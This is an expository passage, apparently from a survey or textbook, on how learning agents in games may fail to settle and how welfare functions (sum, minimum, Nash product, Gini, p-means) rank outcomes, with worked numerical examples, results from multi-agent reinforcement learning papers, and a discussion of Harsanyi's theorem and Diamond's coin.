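| Outcome | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Next to switch | Relative length of stay |
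|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTT | 1 | 9 | 0 | Agent 3 | 1 |
| HTH | 0 | 9 | 1 | Agent 1 | 0.11 |
| TTH | 9 | 0 | 1 | Agent 2 | 10 |
| THH | 9 | 1 | 0 | Agent 3 | 1.1 |
| THT | 0 | 1 | 9 | Agent 1 | 100 |
| HHT | 1 | 0 | 9 | Agent 2 | 11 |

This would matter less if the agents took turns of equal length, since each would then average 3.33. But the stays get longer. The last column follows from the replicator dynamic written in terms of yᵢ, the log-odds of agent i showing heads:

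dyᵢ/dt = 1 − 10xᵢ₋₁

Agent i's log-odds rise by 1 per unit of time while the previous agent shows tails and fall by 9 while that agent shows heads. Agent i switches when its log-odds cross zero. Agent 3, for example, starts showing heads when play reaches HTH. Its log-odds rise during HTH and TTH and then fall nine times as fast during THH, so the stay at THH is a ninth as long as the previous two combined. Its log-odds keep falling during THT and HHT, so the next stay at HTT must last nine times as long as those two combined before agent 3 switches back. The time spent moving between outcomes soon becomes negligible, and each lap eventually takes about 1,000 times as long as the one before.

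The agents' average payoffs therefore never settle. By the end of a stay at THH, agent 1 has been getting 9 for most of the time since play began, so its average payoff is about 8.2, while the other two have averaged about 0.9 each. By the end of the stay at THT, agent 1's average has fallen to 0.9. It reaches 8.2 again only after about 1,000 times as much play as the first time. Average total welfare, however, approaches 10.

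This is typical of such cycles. In *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, Gaunersdorfer (1991) studied processes that are drawn into a cycle of resting points, each unstable in the direction of the next. When the stays near these points lengthen exponentially, the time averages keep moving around the edge of a polygon instead of converging. In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) showed that the averages approach such a polygon in Shapley's game and in the version of three-player matching pennies where both kinds of success give the same payoff. In *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) state the principle that, in many games, the averages under the replicator dynamic behave like the paths of best-response dynamics.

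Agent 1 thus has no long-run average utility to predict. A designer can say only that its running average will keep swinging between about 0.9 and 8.2, and that its final value depends on when play stops. The third premise of the argument from unpredictability is correct about each agent in this game, in the sense that a forecast requires knowing the timing of the cycle, but it is wrong about the sum of the agents' utilities.

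Computer simulations have a further problem, because the probability of an unused action eventually becomes too small for the machine to represent. Gaunersdorfer notes that play then stops at one of the resting points, and that nobody can predict which one. From then on in this game, one agent would get 9 in every round and another would get 0. The agent getting 0 would gain by switching, but it would never try the other action.

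Still, no agent does worse in the long run than at the equilibrium. An agent that shows heads nine times out of ten has an expected payoff of 0.9 whatever the previous agent does, and a no-regret learner must average at least that much in the long run. A mediator could do better for everyone by choosing one agent at random to show heads and telling the other two to show tails. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this is a correlated equilibrium with a total payoff of 10, so each agent expects 3.33.

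### Conditions under which unsettled play does no worse

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that unsettled play has at least the welfare of an equilibrium, averaged over time, if three conditions hold:

- Each agent's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with other agents.
- The agents' total regret per unit of time goes to zero.
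- The agents' average strategies converge to the equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that an agent with no regret earns at least as much as it would have by always playing its own average strategy. Because payoffs come from two-player games, a fixed strategy earns the same average payoff against the others' actual play as against their average strategies. Total welfare is therefore at least that of the average strategies, which by assumption approach the equilibrium.

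The conditions hold for the replicator dynamic and related rules when payoffs come from two-player games and the game is monotone. Let rₖ(x) be the list of payoffs that each of agent k's actions would earn at the joint policy x. A game is monotone if Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ) · (rₖ(x) − rₖ(y)) ≤ 0 for all joint policies x and y. Roughly, this means that moving towards an action never makes it more attractive overall. Zero-sum games are monotone, but their total payoff is always 0, so the theorem adds nothing for them. The theorem doesn't apply to the game with M = 9 because the average strategies never settle, although its conclusion is true in that game. Hussain and colleagues also warn that one agent may lose throughout, and that all agents may be worse off for a while than at the equilibrium.

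They also examined how making learning settle affects welfare. In their model, agents explore at a rate τ, and once learning settles, each action's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/τ). Learning converges to a unique resting point in any game with N agents if τ is above δ(N − 1), where δ is the most that one agent's change of action can alter another agent's payoff from a given action. Play became more settled and welfare generally fell when they raised τ in matching pennies, in a three-agent version of Shapley's game and in random games with five or seven agents.

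With M = 9, δ is 9, and any τ above 18 is enough. At τ = 18, each agent shows heads about 45% of the time and expects about 2.5, for a total of 7.4. This total is about a quarter below the maximum welfare, but every agent now gets the same predictable amount, including the one that would otherwise have been stuck at 0.

*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) drops the requirement that averages converge, but only for games in which agents form a circle, have two actions each and respond only to the agent before them. The theorem requires that an agent's four payoffs all differ, and that the action it prefers the previous agent to take depends on its own action. Time-averaged welfare is then at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. As in the game with M = 9, each agent can guarantee itself the payoff it gets at a particular equilibrium,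 and a learner without regret earns at least that much.

Play in these games is also never chaotic under a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic. Play that stays away from the edge of the space of joint policies comes to rest, repeats a cycle or moves along paths between resting points. Czechowski and Piliouras simulated a circle of five agents with M = 3. The total is 3.75 at equilibrium, but almost all starting points lead to a cycle with a total of 8.

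When learners do better, others may do worse. Ligett and Piliouras, in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, discuss markets in which firms compete by setting prices. In equilibrium, prices equal costs and the firms make no profit. Firms that use no-regret learning can make substantial profits, but their customers pay higher prices. Whether welfare rises depends on whether it includes the customers' utilities.

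### When unsettled play is much worse

Goemans and colleagues introduced the **price of sinking** to measure the welfare of agents that keep moving without reaching an equilibrium. At each step, a randomly chosen agent switches to its best response. The agents end up in a sink equilibrium, defined here by best responses alone instead of all improving moves. Its value is the average welfare over a long random walk inside it. The price of sinking is the highest possible welfare divided by the value of the worst sink equilibrium. For the game with M = 9, the price of sinking is 1, while the price of anarchy is 3.7.

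The comparison can also go the other way. In an example from the same article, each of n agents can either behave responsibly and get 1 for certain, or misbehave in one of several ways. The choices of the agents that misbehave jointly determine a single winner among them, who gets 2, while the rest of them get 0. An agent that knows what the others are doing can always win by choosing the right way to misbehave.

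The total is highest, at n + 1, when exactly one agent misbehaves. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent expects at least 1, because it could get that by behaving responsibly, so the total is at least n. But there is no pure equilibrium, and an agent's best response is always to misbehave in whichever way would win. Once each agent has moved, all of them are misbehaving. They then take turns displacing the winner, and the total stays at 2. With ten agents, the optimum is 11, every equilibrium has a total of at least 10, and best-response play stays at 2, so the price of anarchy is at most 1.1 and the price of sinking is 5.5. By reducing the winner's prize to slightly more than 1, Goemans and colleagues bring the price of anarchy close to 1 and the price of sinking close to n.

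The loss here comes from how the agents respond, since unsettled play alone would not produce such a loss. An agent that has averaged 0.2 in a group of ten could have had at least 1 by behaving responsibly throughout, so its regret is at least 0.8 per round. No-regret learners would each average at least 1 in the long run, and the group would average at least 10 whether or not it settled. The example is a valid-utility game, so smoothness also guarantees such learners half the optimum. For best-response movers in this class of games, Goemans and colleagues prove only that the price of sinking is at most n + 1.

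Even simple best responses do better when one agent's gain can't harm others too much. Goemans and colleagues prove this for drivers choosing routes through a network where delays grow with traffic. If a move saves one driver a lot of time, total delay must also fall. When delays grow linearly, a modest number of random best responses brings expected total delay to within a constant factor of the optimum, although reaching an equilibrium may take exponentially many moves. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) derives further guarantees for best-response play that doesn't converge.

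Chaotic play usually does less harm. In the two-road example of Palaiopanos and colleagues, both drivers take the first road with probability x, and their expected total cost is 1.4 − 1.6x + 1.2x². At the equilibrium, x = 0.75 and the cost is 0.875. Chaotic play has the same long-run average x, but the squared term raises the average cost by 1.2 times the variance of x. Over the first 14 rounds starting from x = 0.6, the average cost is about 0.98, or 12% more than at the equilibrium.

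*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves that if learning is unstable near an equilibrium, in a specific sense, the equilibrium is not "strategically Pareto optimal". Loosely, the agents could all do better by acting together, so leaving the equilibrium might be good for them. The word "strategically" is needed because standard learning rules ignore any part of an agent's payoff that the agent cannot affect. Welfare includes that part, so more generally, no result based only on agents' incentives can determine how well off unsettled play leaves them.

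Suppose that in the game with M = 9, each agent also receives 10 whenever the other two match each other. No agent can influence its own bonus, so the replicator dynamic and the equilibrium do not change. At each of the six outcomes in the cycle, one agent gets the bonus, which raises the total payoff from 10 to 20. At the equilibrium, each agent gets the bonus 82% of the time, which raises the total from 2.7 to 27.3. The cycle now gives a lower total than the equilibrium, although it gave a higher one without the bonus. The best outcomes are now the two in which all three agents show the same side, which the learners avoid.

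## Social welfare functions and how they rank outcomes

In the game with M = 9, the cycle gives the three agents a higher total utility than settled play, but at every outcome of the cycle one of them gets nothing. A designer who objects to this needs a social welfare function other than total utility.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that adding up utilities is a value judgement like any other, even though it can look neutral. They say the same of every objective that takes an unweighted average, including classifier accuracy. A designer who trains agents on their average reward has therefore chosen a welfare function, perhaps without noticing.

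### Four functions and three outcomes

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the utilities of n agents at some outcome. Four common welfare functions are:

- **Utilitarian sum**: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- **Egalitarian minimum**: the lowest of u₁, …, uₙ
- **Nash product**: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- **Generalised Gini function**: w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

In the Gini function, u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and decrease (w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0), so the worst-off agent counts most.

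Suppose a designer can bring about one of three outcomes for three agents. None of them Pareto-dominates another, and the welfare functions disagree about which is best. The Gini scores here use weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6:

| | A = (12, 6, 1) | B = (8, 6, 3) | C = (4, 4, 4) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 19 | 17 | 12 | A |
| **Product** | 72 | 144 | 64 | B |
| **Gini** | 4.5 | 4.83 | 4 | B |
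| **Minimum** | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |

When the outcome changes from A to B, the first agent loses 4 and the third gains 2, so the sum of utilities falls. The product doubles, because the first agent keeps two thirds of its utility while the third agent's triples. Going from B to C raises the minimum utility by 1, but the other two agents lose a total of 6.

The Gini result depends on the weights. A comes first with the nearly equal weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, but C comes first with 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

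A Gini function assigns weights by rank, whereas an ordinary weighted sum gives each named agent a fixed weight. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery company whose learning system neglects some locations. When its engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the system starts to neglect others. A Gini function would shift the largest weight to whichever location was doing worst.

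### Efficiency, impartiality and equality

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask three things of a welfare function, all of which come from economics:

- **Efficiency.** Welfare rises if at least one agent gains and nobody loses.
- **Impartiality.** Welfare stays the same if agents swap utilities, so (12, 6, 1) and (1, 12, 6) have the same score.
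- **Preference for equality.** Welfare rises if some utility moves from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

Moving 1 unit from the first agent to the third turns B into (7, 6, 4). The sum stays at 17, so ranking outcomes by their sum does not favor equality. The product rises from 144 to 168, the Gini score from 4.83 to 5.17, and the minimum from 3 to 4.

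However, the minimum does not always rise when an outcome becomes more equal or more efficient. Moving 2 units from the first agent to the second turns A into (10, 8, 1), and the minimum is still 1. It also stays at 4 if one agent in C goes from 4 to 9 and no other agent loses anything. Such changes never lower the minimum, so it satisfies efficiency and the preference for equality, but only in a weak sense. Fan and colleagues mention the usual fix, which is to break ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on.

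| | Efficiency | Impartiality | Preference for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Minimum** | Weakly | Yes | Weakly |
| **Product** | Yes, if all utilities are positive | Yes | Yes, if all utilities are positive |
| **Gini** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Gini function is efficient because its weights are positive, impartial because it sorts the utilities, and favors equality because its weights decrease. The product requires positive utilities because a single zero makes it zero, whatever the other utilities are. For example, (0, 5, 5) and (0, 50, 50) both have a product of 0.

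### A family that includes the sum, the product and the minimum

The sum, product and minimum all belong to one family, the p-means. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define them for positive utilities and any p up to 1:

Mₚ(u) = [ (u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the p-mean is the average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it converges to the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), which ranks them in the same order as the product. As p goes to minus infinity, it converges to the minimum. Every p-mean with a finite p below 1 satisfies all three properties when utilities are positive.

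Lowering p gives more weight to the agents who have the least. In the example, A is best for p above about 0.58, B for p between about −3.4 and 0.58, and C for anything lower. At p = −1, the scores are 2.4 for A, 4.8 for B and 4 for C. Because B is best over a wide range, a designer who is unsure of the exact value of p may not need to settle it.

### Changing the scale of one agent's utility

Now multiply the third agent's utility by 5, as if somebody had recorded it in a smaller unit:

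| | A = (12, 6, 5) | B = (8, 6, 15) | C = (4, 4, 20) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 23 | 29 | 28 | B |
| **Product** | 360 | 720 | 320 | B |
| **Gini** | 6.5 | 8.17 | 6.67 | B |
| **Minimum** | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |

The sum previously ranked A first and the minimum ranked C first, but both now rank B first. The Gini function still ranks B first, but A and C have swapped places. Only the product gives the same ranking as before.

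The sum compares absolute gains and losses. Going from A to B still lowers the first agent's utility by 4, but it now raises the third agent's by 10 instead of 2. The minimum compares utility levels. The lowest utility in B used to be the third agent's 3 and is now the second agent's 6. The product compares proportions. The third agent's utility is three times as high in B as in A whatever the unit, so B's product is always twice A's. Rescaling one agent's utility multiplies every outcome's product by the same number, so their order stays the same.

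Fan and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because a designer who uses the product doesn't have to tune the relative sizes of different agents' rewards. If everyone's utility is multiplied by the same factor, the order of outcomes stays the same under all four functions.

The product's ranking instead depends on where zero is set. Adding 7 to every utility leaves the order unchanged under the sum, the minimum and the Gini function. Under the product, A now scores 19 × 13 × 8 = 1,976 and B scores 15 × 13 × 10 = 1,950, so A overtakes B.

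Learning algorithms often add a constant like this to keep utilities positive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), for example, adds 5 when it calculates Nash welfare in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some agents clean a river. The learning method selected for total harvest collected 1,405 apples, with a Nash welfare of 65. The method selected for Nash welfare collected 1,353 apples, under 4% fewer, but divided them much more evenly, with a Nash welfare of 270. However, with the added constant, an agent with nothing no longer reduces the product to zero. In the same game, one setting chosen for its Nash welfare still left an agent with nothing.

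### Averaging before or after applying the welfare function

When outcomes involve chance, a designer also has to decide whether to average utilities first and then apply the welfare function (SER) or to apply it to each possible outcome and then average (ESR). Suppose one policy flips a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and another gives (4, 4) for certain. Judged by the minimum, they score:

| | Coin flip | Certain (4, 4) |
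|---|---|---|
| **SER** | minimum of (5, 5) = 5 | 4 |
| **ESR** | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 4 |

SER favours the coin flip and ESR favours the certain outcome. The product ranks them the same way: the coin flip scores 25 and the certain outcome 16 under SER, but the coin flip scores 0 and the certain outcome 16 under ESR. With the sum, the coin flip scores 10 and the certain outcome 8 under both.

The minimum, the Gini function and the p-means are concave, meaning that an average of several outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their scores. For these functions, a policy's SER value is therefore never below its ESR value.

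Researchers disagree about which criterion captures fairness. Fan and colleagues choose ESR because SER can count a policy as fair when it is unfair in every single episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, say that only SER, the welfare of average returns, guarantees fair treatment. Which criterion fits depends largely on whether the losing agent gets another chance. If the policy flips the coin every day for a year, both agents average close to 5 a day, but if it flips the coin only once, one of them gets nothing.

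When agents have their own non-linear utility functions, a designer has a third option. The designer can apply each agent's utility function to every episode, average the results for each agent, and then apply the welfare function to those averages. If each agent has one reward and no further utility function, this is the same as SER. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this simpler case and defines welfare over each agent's expected return.

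### Why a learner may need to remember past returns

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the total reward being a sum over steps. An agent maximizing this total can ignore what it has already earned, because past rewards add the same amount whatever it does next. This is still true when welfare is the sum of the agents' returns, but not for the other welfare functions. For example, if two agents get rewards of (4, 0) in one step and (0, 4) in the next, the minimum reward is 0 in each step, but the minimum total over both steps is 4.

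*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) builds a decision problem from this. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In the second step, the learner chooses between the same two rewards. A learner that remembers the first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), for an ESR value of 4. A learner that sees only the current state repeats the first reward half the time. Its minimum is 0 in those cases, so its ESR value is 2.

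Under Gini welfare, the best action can also depend on past returns. Siddique, Li and Cao give an example in which the returns so far are (10, 0), the lower return has weight 0.8 and the higher 0.2, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future returns count, the first option scores 2 and the second 5. If past returns count too, the first leads to (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second to (15, 5), which scores 7.

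The way round this is to make past returns part of the state. Let Rₜ be the list of everyone's returns up to step t. The learner then gets a reward equal to the change in welfare:

reward at step t = W(Rₜ₊₁) − W(Rₜ)

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to W(R_T) − W(R₀). In Vamplew and Foale's example, a learner that starts with (4, 0) gets a reward of 0 in the first step and 4 in the second. Non-linear welfare can therefore be split into single-step rewards, but only if those rewards depend on the past. Siddique, Li and colleagues prove that maximising these rewards maximises expected final welfare, which is the ESR objective, although they argued for SER.

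When several agents carry out the policy, each may need to know everyone's returns so far, not just its own.

### What remembering costs

The number of possible histories grows quickly. With ten agents, 100 steps and returns recorded only to the nearest whole unit, there can be around 100¹⁰ combinations of past returns. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose gradually forgetting the past:

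Zᵢᵗ = γₚ Zᵢᵗ⁻¹ + uᵢᵗ

Here uᵢᵗ is the utility agent i receives at step t, Zᵢᵗ is the learner's memory for agent i, and γₚ is between 0 and 1. If uᵢᵗ never exceeds 1, Zᵢᵗ never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), however long the episode lasts. With γₚ = 0.99, the limit is 100.

They tested this on a central allocator that gives out two items per step among ten agents. Two of the agents always value the items highly, so giving each item to whoever values it most would leave the others with little. The allocator trained for a million steps with a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and its reward was mostly the change in Nash or egalitarian welfare. An allocator that remembered everything worked in episodes of up to 500 steps. In episodes of 10,000 steps, it divided the items no more equally than one with no memory, while allocators with fading memory still learned to divide them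 fairly. A memory of about 10 steps was enough for Nash welfare, but egalitarian welfare needed about 100 because the minimum gives the learner a signal less often.

Forgetting also changes the goal. If Alice has been receiving items for ten steps before Bob joins, an egalitarian allocator with full memory gives everything to Bob until he catches up. An allocator that forgets starts serving Alice again sooner. Kumar and Yeoh think this may be fairer to Alice, since Bob was absent rather than passed over, but it would hurt somebody with a real claim to compensation.

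Vamplew and Foale also point out that a learner whose choices depend on past rewards still needs to observe those rewards after training. This is easy in a video game but hard for a robot whose rewards came from motion-capture equipment in a laboratory. A model that predicts the rewards is only a partial substitute. In their example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which doesn't help the learner choose its second action. If a safe route to (3, 3) were also available, a learner without access to the real rewards should take it, for an ESR value of 3 instead of 2. They therefore recommend training with the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones will be missing later.

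Even with perfect memory, finding the best policy can be hard. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every problem. The proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a learning problem. Each state is one item, each action gives the item to one person, and the episode ends when all the items are gone. The learning problem is hard even though nothing is random and the rules are fully known, because a good policy would solve a division problem already known to be hard.

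### Optimising average returns instead

SER is easier, at least for a single controller. If the controller can randomise, the average returns it can achieve form a convex set, so any local maximum of a concave welfare function over that set is also a global maximum. Fan and colleagues note that an efficient method exists for Nash welfare in this case. Memory also matters less. In Vamplew and Foale's first example, a learner without memory can flip a coin in the second step, which gives both users 4 on average and an SER value of 4.

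Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this approach to several agents that learn together. Their welfare function adds up x^(1−α)/(1 − α) over the agents' expected returns x, or ln x if α = 1. With α = 1 − p, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the p-mean. At each update, the algorithm estimates how a change in behaviour would affect each agent's return, and weights that effect by

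1 / (ν + Vᵢ)^α

where Vᵢ is agent i's current expected return and ν is a small constant that keeps the sum positive. The agents update their policies one after another, and each may change its policy only slightly at a time.

In outcome A, with ν close to 0, one more unit of return for the third agent counts 12 times as much as one more for the first when α = 1, and 144 times as much when α = 2. Xu and colleagues found that higher values of α generally made the division more equal, but that learning became unstable above α = 1 because it then depended almost entirely on the worst-off agents.

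In the idealised version of the algorithm, welfare never falls, and the joint policies approach ones where no agent can raise welfare by changing its policy alone. These policies do not necessarily maximise welfare. For example, the two commuters with a weight of 0.7 on cost could both keep taking the train even if they wanted to maximise their total utility. The total is −25 when both take the train and −20 when they share a taxi, but it drops to −29.5 if only one of them switches.

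### A test of Gini welfare

To make an existing policy fairer without retraining it, Siddique, Li and colleagues train a second network to estimate how much Gini welfare each action will add, given the state and the returns so far. When the agent acts, the method adds the original policy's score for each action to the second network's score and turns the sums into probabilities.

One of their tests is a 10 × 10 grid where a single agent harvests four crops that differ in value and regrow at different speeds. Each crop stands for one user. They compared three versions of PPO over five runs:

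| | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on total reward** | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| **Same, adjusted while acting** | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| **Trained on Gini welfare** | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The original agent harvested almost only its best crop. The adjustment raised the total, with about 80 units coming from the two middle crops, but the worst-off crop still yielded almost nothing. Training on Gini welfare from the start raised the worst-off crop to 52 but lowered the total by almost a third. How steeply the weights fall determines which of the last two results has the higher Gini welfare.

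Choosing a fair objective did not guarantee a fair result. When Siddique, Li and colleagues trained two other standard algorithms on Gini welfare, the worst-off crop got 0.00 with one and 0.05 with the other. Training on Gini welfare worked better in a simpler task with two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, where it produced the most even populations of all the methods tested.

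### A few policies for a whole range of welfare functions

Choosing p before training is difficult because nobody yet knows how each value would affect people. Kim and colleagues instead compute a small portfolio of policies in which, for every p up to 1, at least one policy comes close to the highest achievable p-mean. Decision-makers can then compare what these policies do.

The three earlier outcomes show why a few options can be enough. B alone achieves at least 75% of the best score for every p. It does worst under the minimum, where it scores 3 and C scores 4. Choosing the better of B and C for each p raises the guarantee to 89%. This pair does worst under the sum, where B scores 17 and A scores 19.

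For a guarantee of 90%, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/0.9), where N is the number of people or groups affected. For N = 12 this is about −23.6. At this value the p-mean is already so close to the minimum that the best policy here also meets the guarantee for every lower p.
2. Find the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the guarantee, and move there.
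4. Repeat until p reaches 1.

Raising p never lowers a policy's score, so the search in step 3 can cover whole intervals of p without testing every value. If a policy's score at the bottom of an interval is at least 90% of the best possible score at the top, the policy meets the guarantee for every p in the interval.

The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/0.9), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. It does not depend on how many people are affected.

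Kim and colleagues tried the method on three problems. One was a simulated disaster in which 12 groups of neighbourhoods needed aid. Another used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message and has staff to call only some of them each week. The third was a simulated taxi serving four routes. The guarantees achieved were:

| | Portfolio size | This method | Random values of p | Random policies |
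|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disaster aid** | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| **Disaster aid** | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| **Health calls** | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| **Taxi** | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

For disaster aid, picking two values of p at random did nearly as well as the careful search, so the search mattered most for the taxi problem. The careful search also takes more computation. The five-policy portfolio for disaster aid required solving 62 optimisation problems and reached 1.000, while a quicker method required solving only five and reached 0.921. In all three problems, Kim and colleagues chose from a fixed set of policies they had already trained, so the guarantees are relative to the best policy in that set.

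### Welfare that depends on more than utilities

All these functions use only the agents' utilities, so two outcomes with the same utilities always get the same score. In the traffic example of Rădulescu and colleagues, welfare may also depend on pollution and waiting times. Two timing plans for the lights may be equally good for every driver while one produces more exhaust fumes, and only a function that includes pollution can score them differently.

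Such a function can also rank one outcome above another that every agent prefers. Suppose the designer subtracts the pollution level from the sum of utilities. Outcome C, with utilities (4, 4, 4) and no pollution, scores 12. An outcome with utilities (5, 5, 5) and a pollution level of 6 scores 9, although all three drivers are better off. This ranking is reasonable if other people breathe the fumes. The designer could instead count those people as agents and go back to a function of utilities alone, but would then have to estimate a utility function for each of them.

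Sharing waiting time equally doesn't produce equal utilities. Two minutes at a red light may reduce an ambulance's utility far more than that of a driver out for a Sunday trip. Both would wait two minutes under a function that rewards equal waiting times, while the ambulance would go first under one that rewards equal utilities.

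## What could justify one welfare function over another

Outcomes A = (12, 6, 1), B = (8, 6, 3) and C = (4, 4, 4) each come first under at least one welfare function, so a designer needs a reason to prefer one function to another. The best-known attempt to give one is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He started from assumptions that don't involve adding utilities and concluded that welfare must be a weighted sum of them.

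### Harsanyi's theorem

The assumptions concern lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them roughly as follows:

- **Individual rationality.** Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. Person i has a number uᵢ(x) for each outcome x, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility, and ranks lotteries by the average of that number.
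- **Social rationality.** The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall also obeys expected utility theory.
- **Unanimity.** If lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The weighted sum follows in four steps:

1. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. The social value V(p) of a lottery therefore depends only on the list U(p) of everyone's expected utilities, so V(p) = W(U(p)) for some function W.
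2. Take a biased coin that leads to p with probability α and to q otherwise. By individual rationality, the list of expected utilities for the coin is αU(p) + (1 − α)U(q). By social rationality, its social value is αV(p) + (1 − α)V(q).
3. Hence W(αU(p) + (1 − α)U(q)) = αW(U(p)) + (1 − α)W(U(q)).
4. A function with this property has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, apart from a constant. Unanimity allows all the weights to be positive.

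The theorem excludes the product, the minimum and the Gini function when the utilities are VNM utilities. The earlier choice between a coin flip over (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a certain (4, 4) shows how these functions conflict with the assumptions. Both people expect 5 from the coin flip, so both prefer it. A designer who averages the minimum over outcomes (ESR) chooses (4, 4), which violates unanimity. A designer who takes the minimum of the average utilities (SER) gives the coin flip a score of 5, although each of its two results scores 0. This violates social rationality, because under expected utility theory a lottery can't be better than its best result.

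Individual rationality can fail too. The athlete in the gym example strictly prefers an even mixture of running and lifting to either activity alone, although the two are equally good. Expected utility theory rules this out, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to a group that includes such an agent.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond criticized social rationality, the assumption that social preferences follow expected utility theory. Epstein and Segal describe his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one indivisible good and two identical people who could receive it. It can give the good to the first person, for utilities of (1, 0), or flip a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, expected utility theory implies that the coin flip is as good as either. Many people think the coin flip is better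 because it gives both people a fair chance. Epstein and Segal also cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the accidents of birth and life history are already a lottery, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer. If artificial randomness had moral value, a society would have reason to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, and few people would think that an improvement. A related reply is that the government would have to keep flipping the coin forever. Once the coin has landed on the first person, the government again faces a choice between (1, 0) and a coin flip, so by the same reasoning it should flip again.

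Epstein and Segal answer that both replies assume a society that ignores lotteries it has already held. In their example, two people have one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money to allocate. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. Welfare, the product of the two people's expected utilities, is highest when a coin flip decides who gets the health and each person gets one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7.

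Suppose the coin gives the health to the first person. Keeping to the plan gives (12, 2), with a product of 24, but giving all the money to the second person gives (10, 3), with a product of 30. A planner that maximizes the product afresh at this point therefore abandons its plan. If the planner instead adds what each person would have had with the opposite coin flip, which is 2 for the first and 12 for the second, the plan scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the change scores 12 × 15 = 180, so it keeps to the plan. The drawback is that the planner has to remember what might have happened as well as what did.

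Giving up social rationality doesn't leave a designer free to choose any function. Epstein and Segal keep unanimity and add two requirements. When two options are equally good overall but people disagree about them, a fair coin flip between them must be better than either. A coin that favours one of the options by two to one must also be as good as a coin that favours the other by two to one. They prove that welfare must then be a quadratic function of expected utilities. If it also treats two people alike and doesn't depend on a common unit of utility, it has the form

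W = c(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with c at least 0 and below 1

At c = 0, this function ranks options by the Nash product, and it approaches the sum as c approaches 1. With c = ½, Diamond's coin flip scores ¾ and giving the good to one person outright scores ½. The minimum is not in this family.

Harsanyi could still reject the preference for randomising, and Epstein and Segal admit they have no argument against someone who sees no value in a fair lottery. But a designer who sees some value in it has to abandon expected utility for the group. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak versions of this kind of fairness contradict expected utility's independence axiom, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is better.

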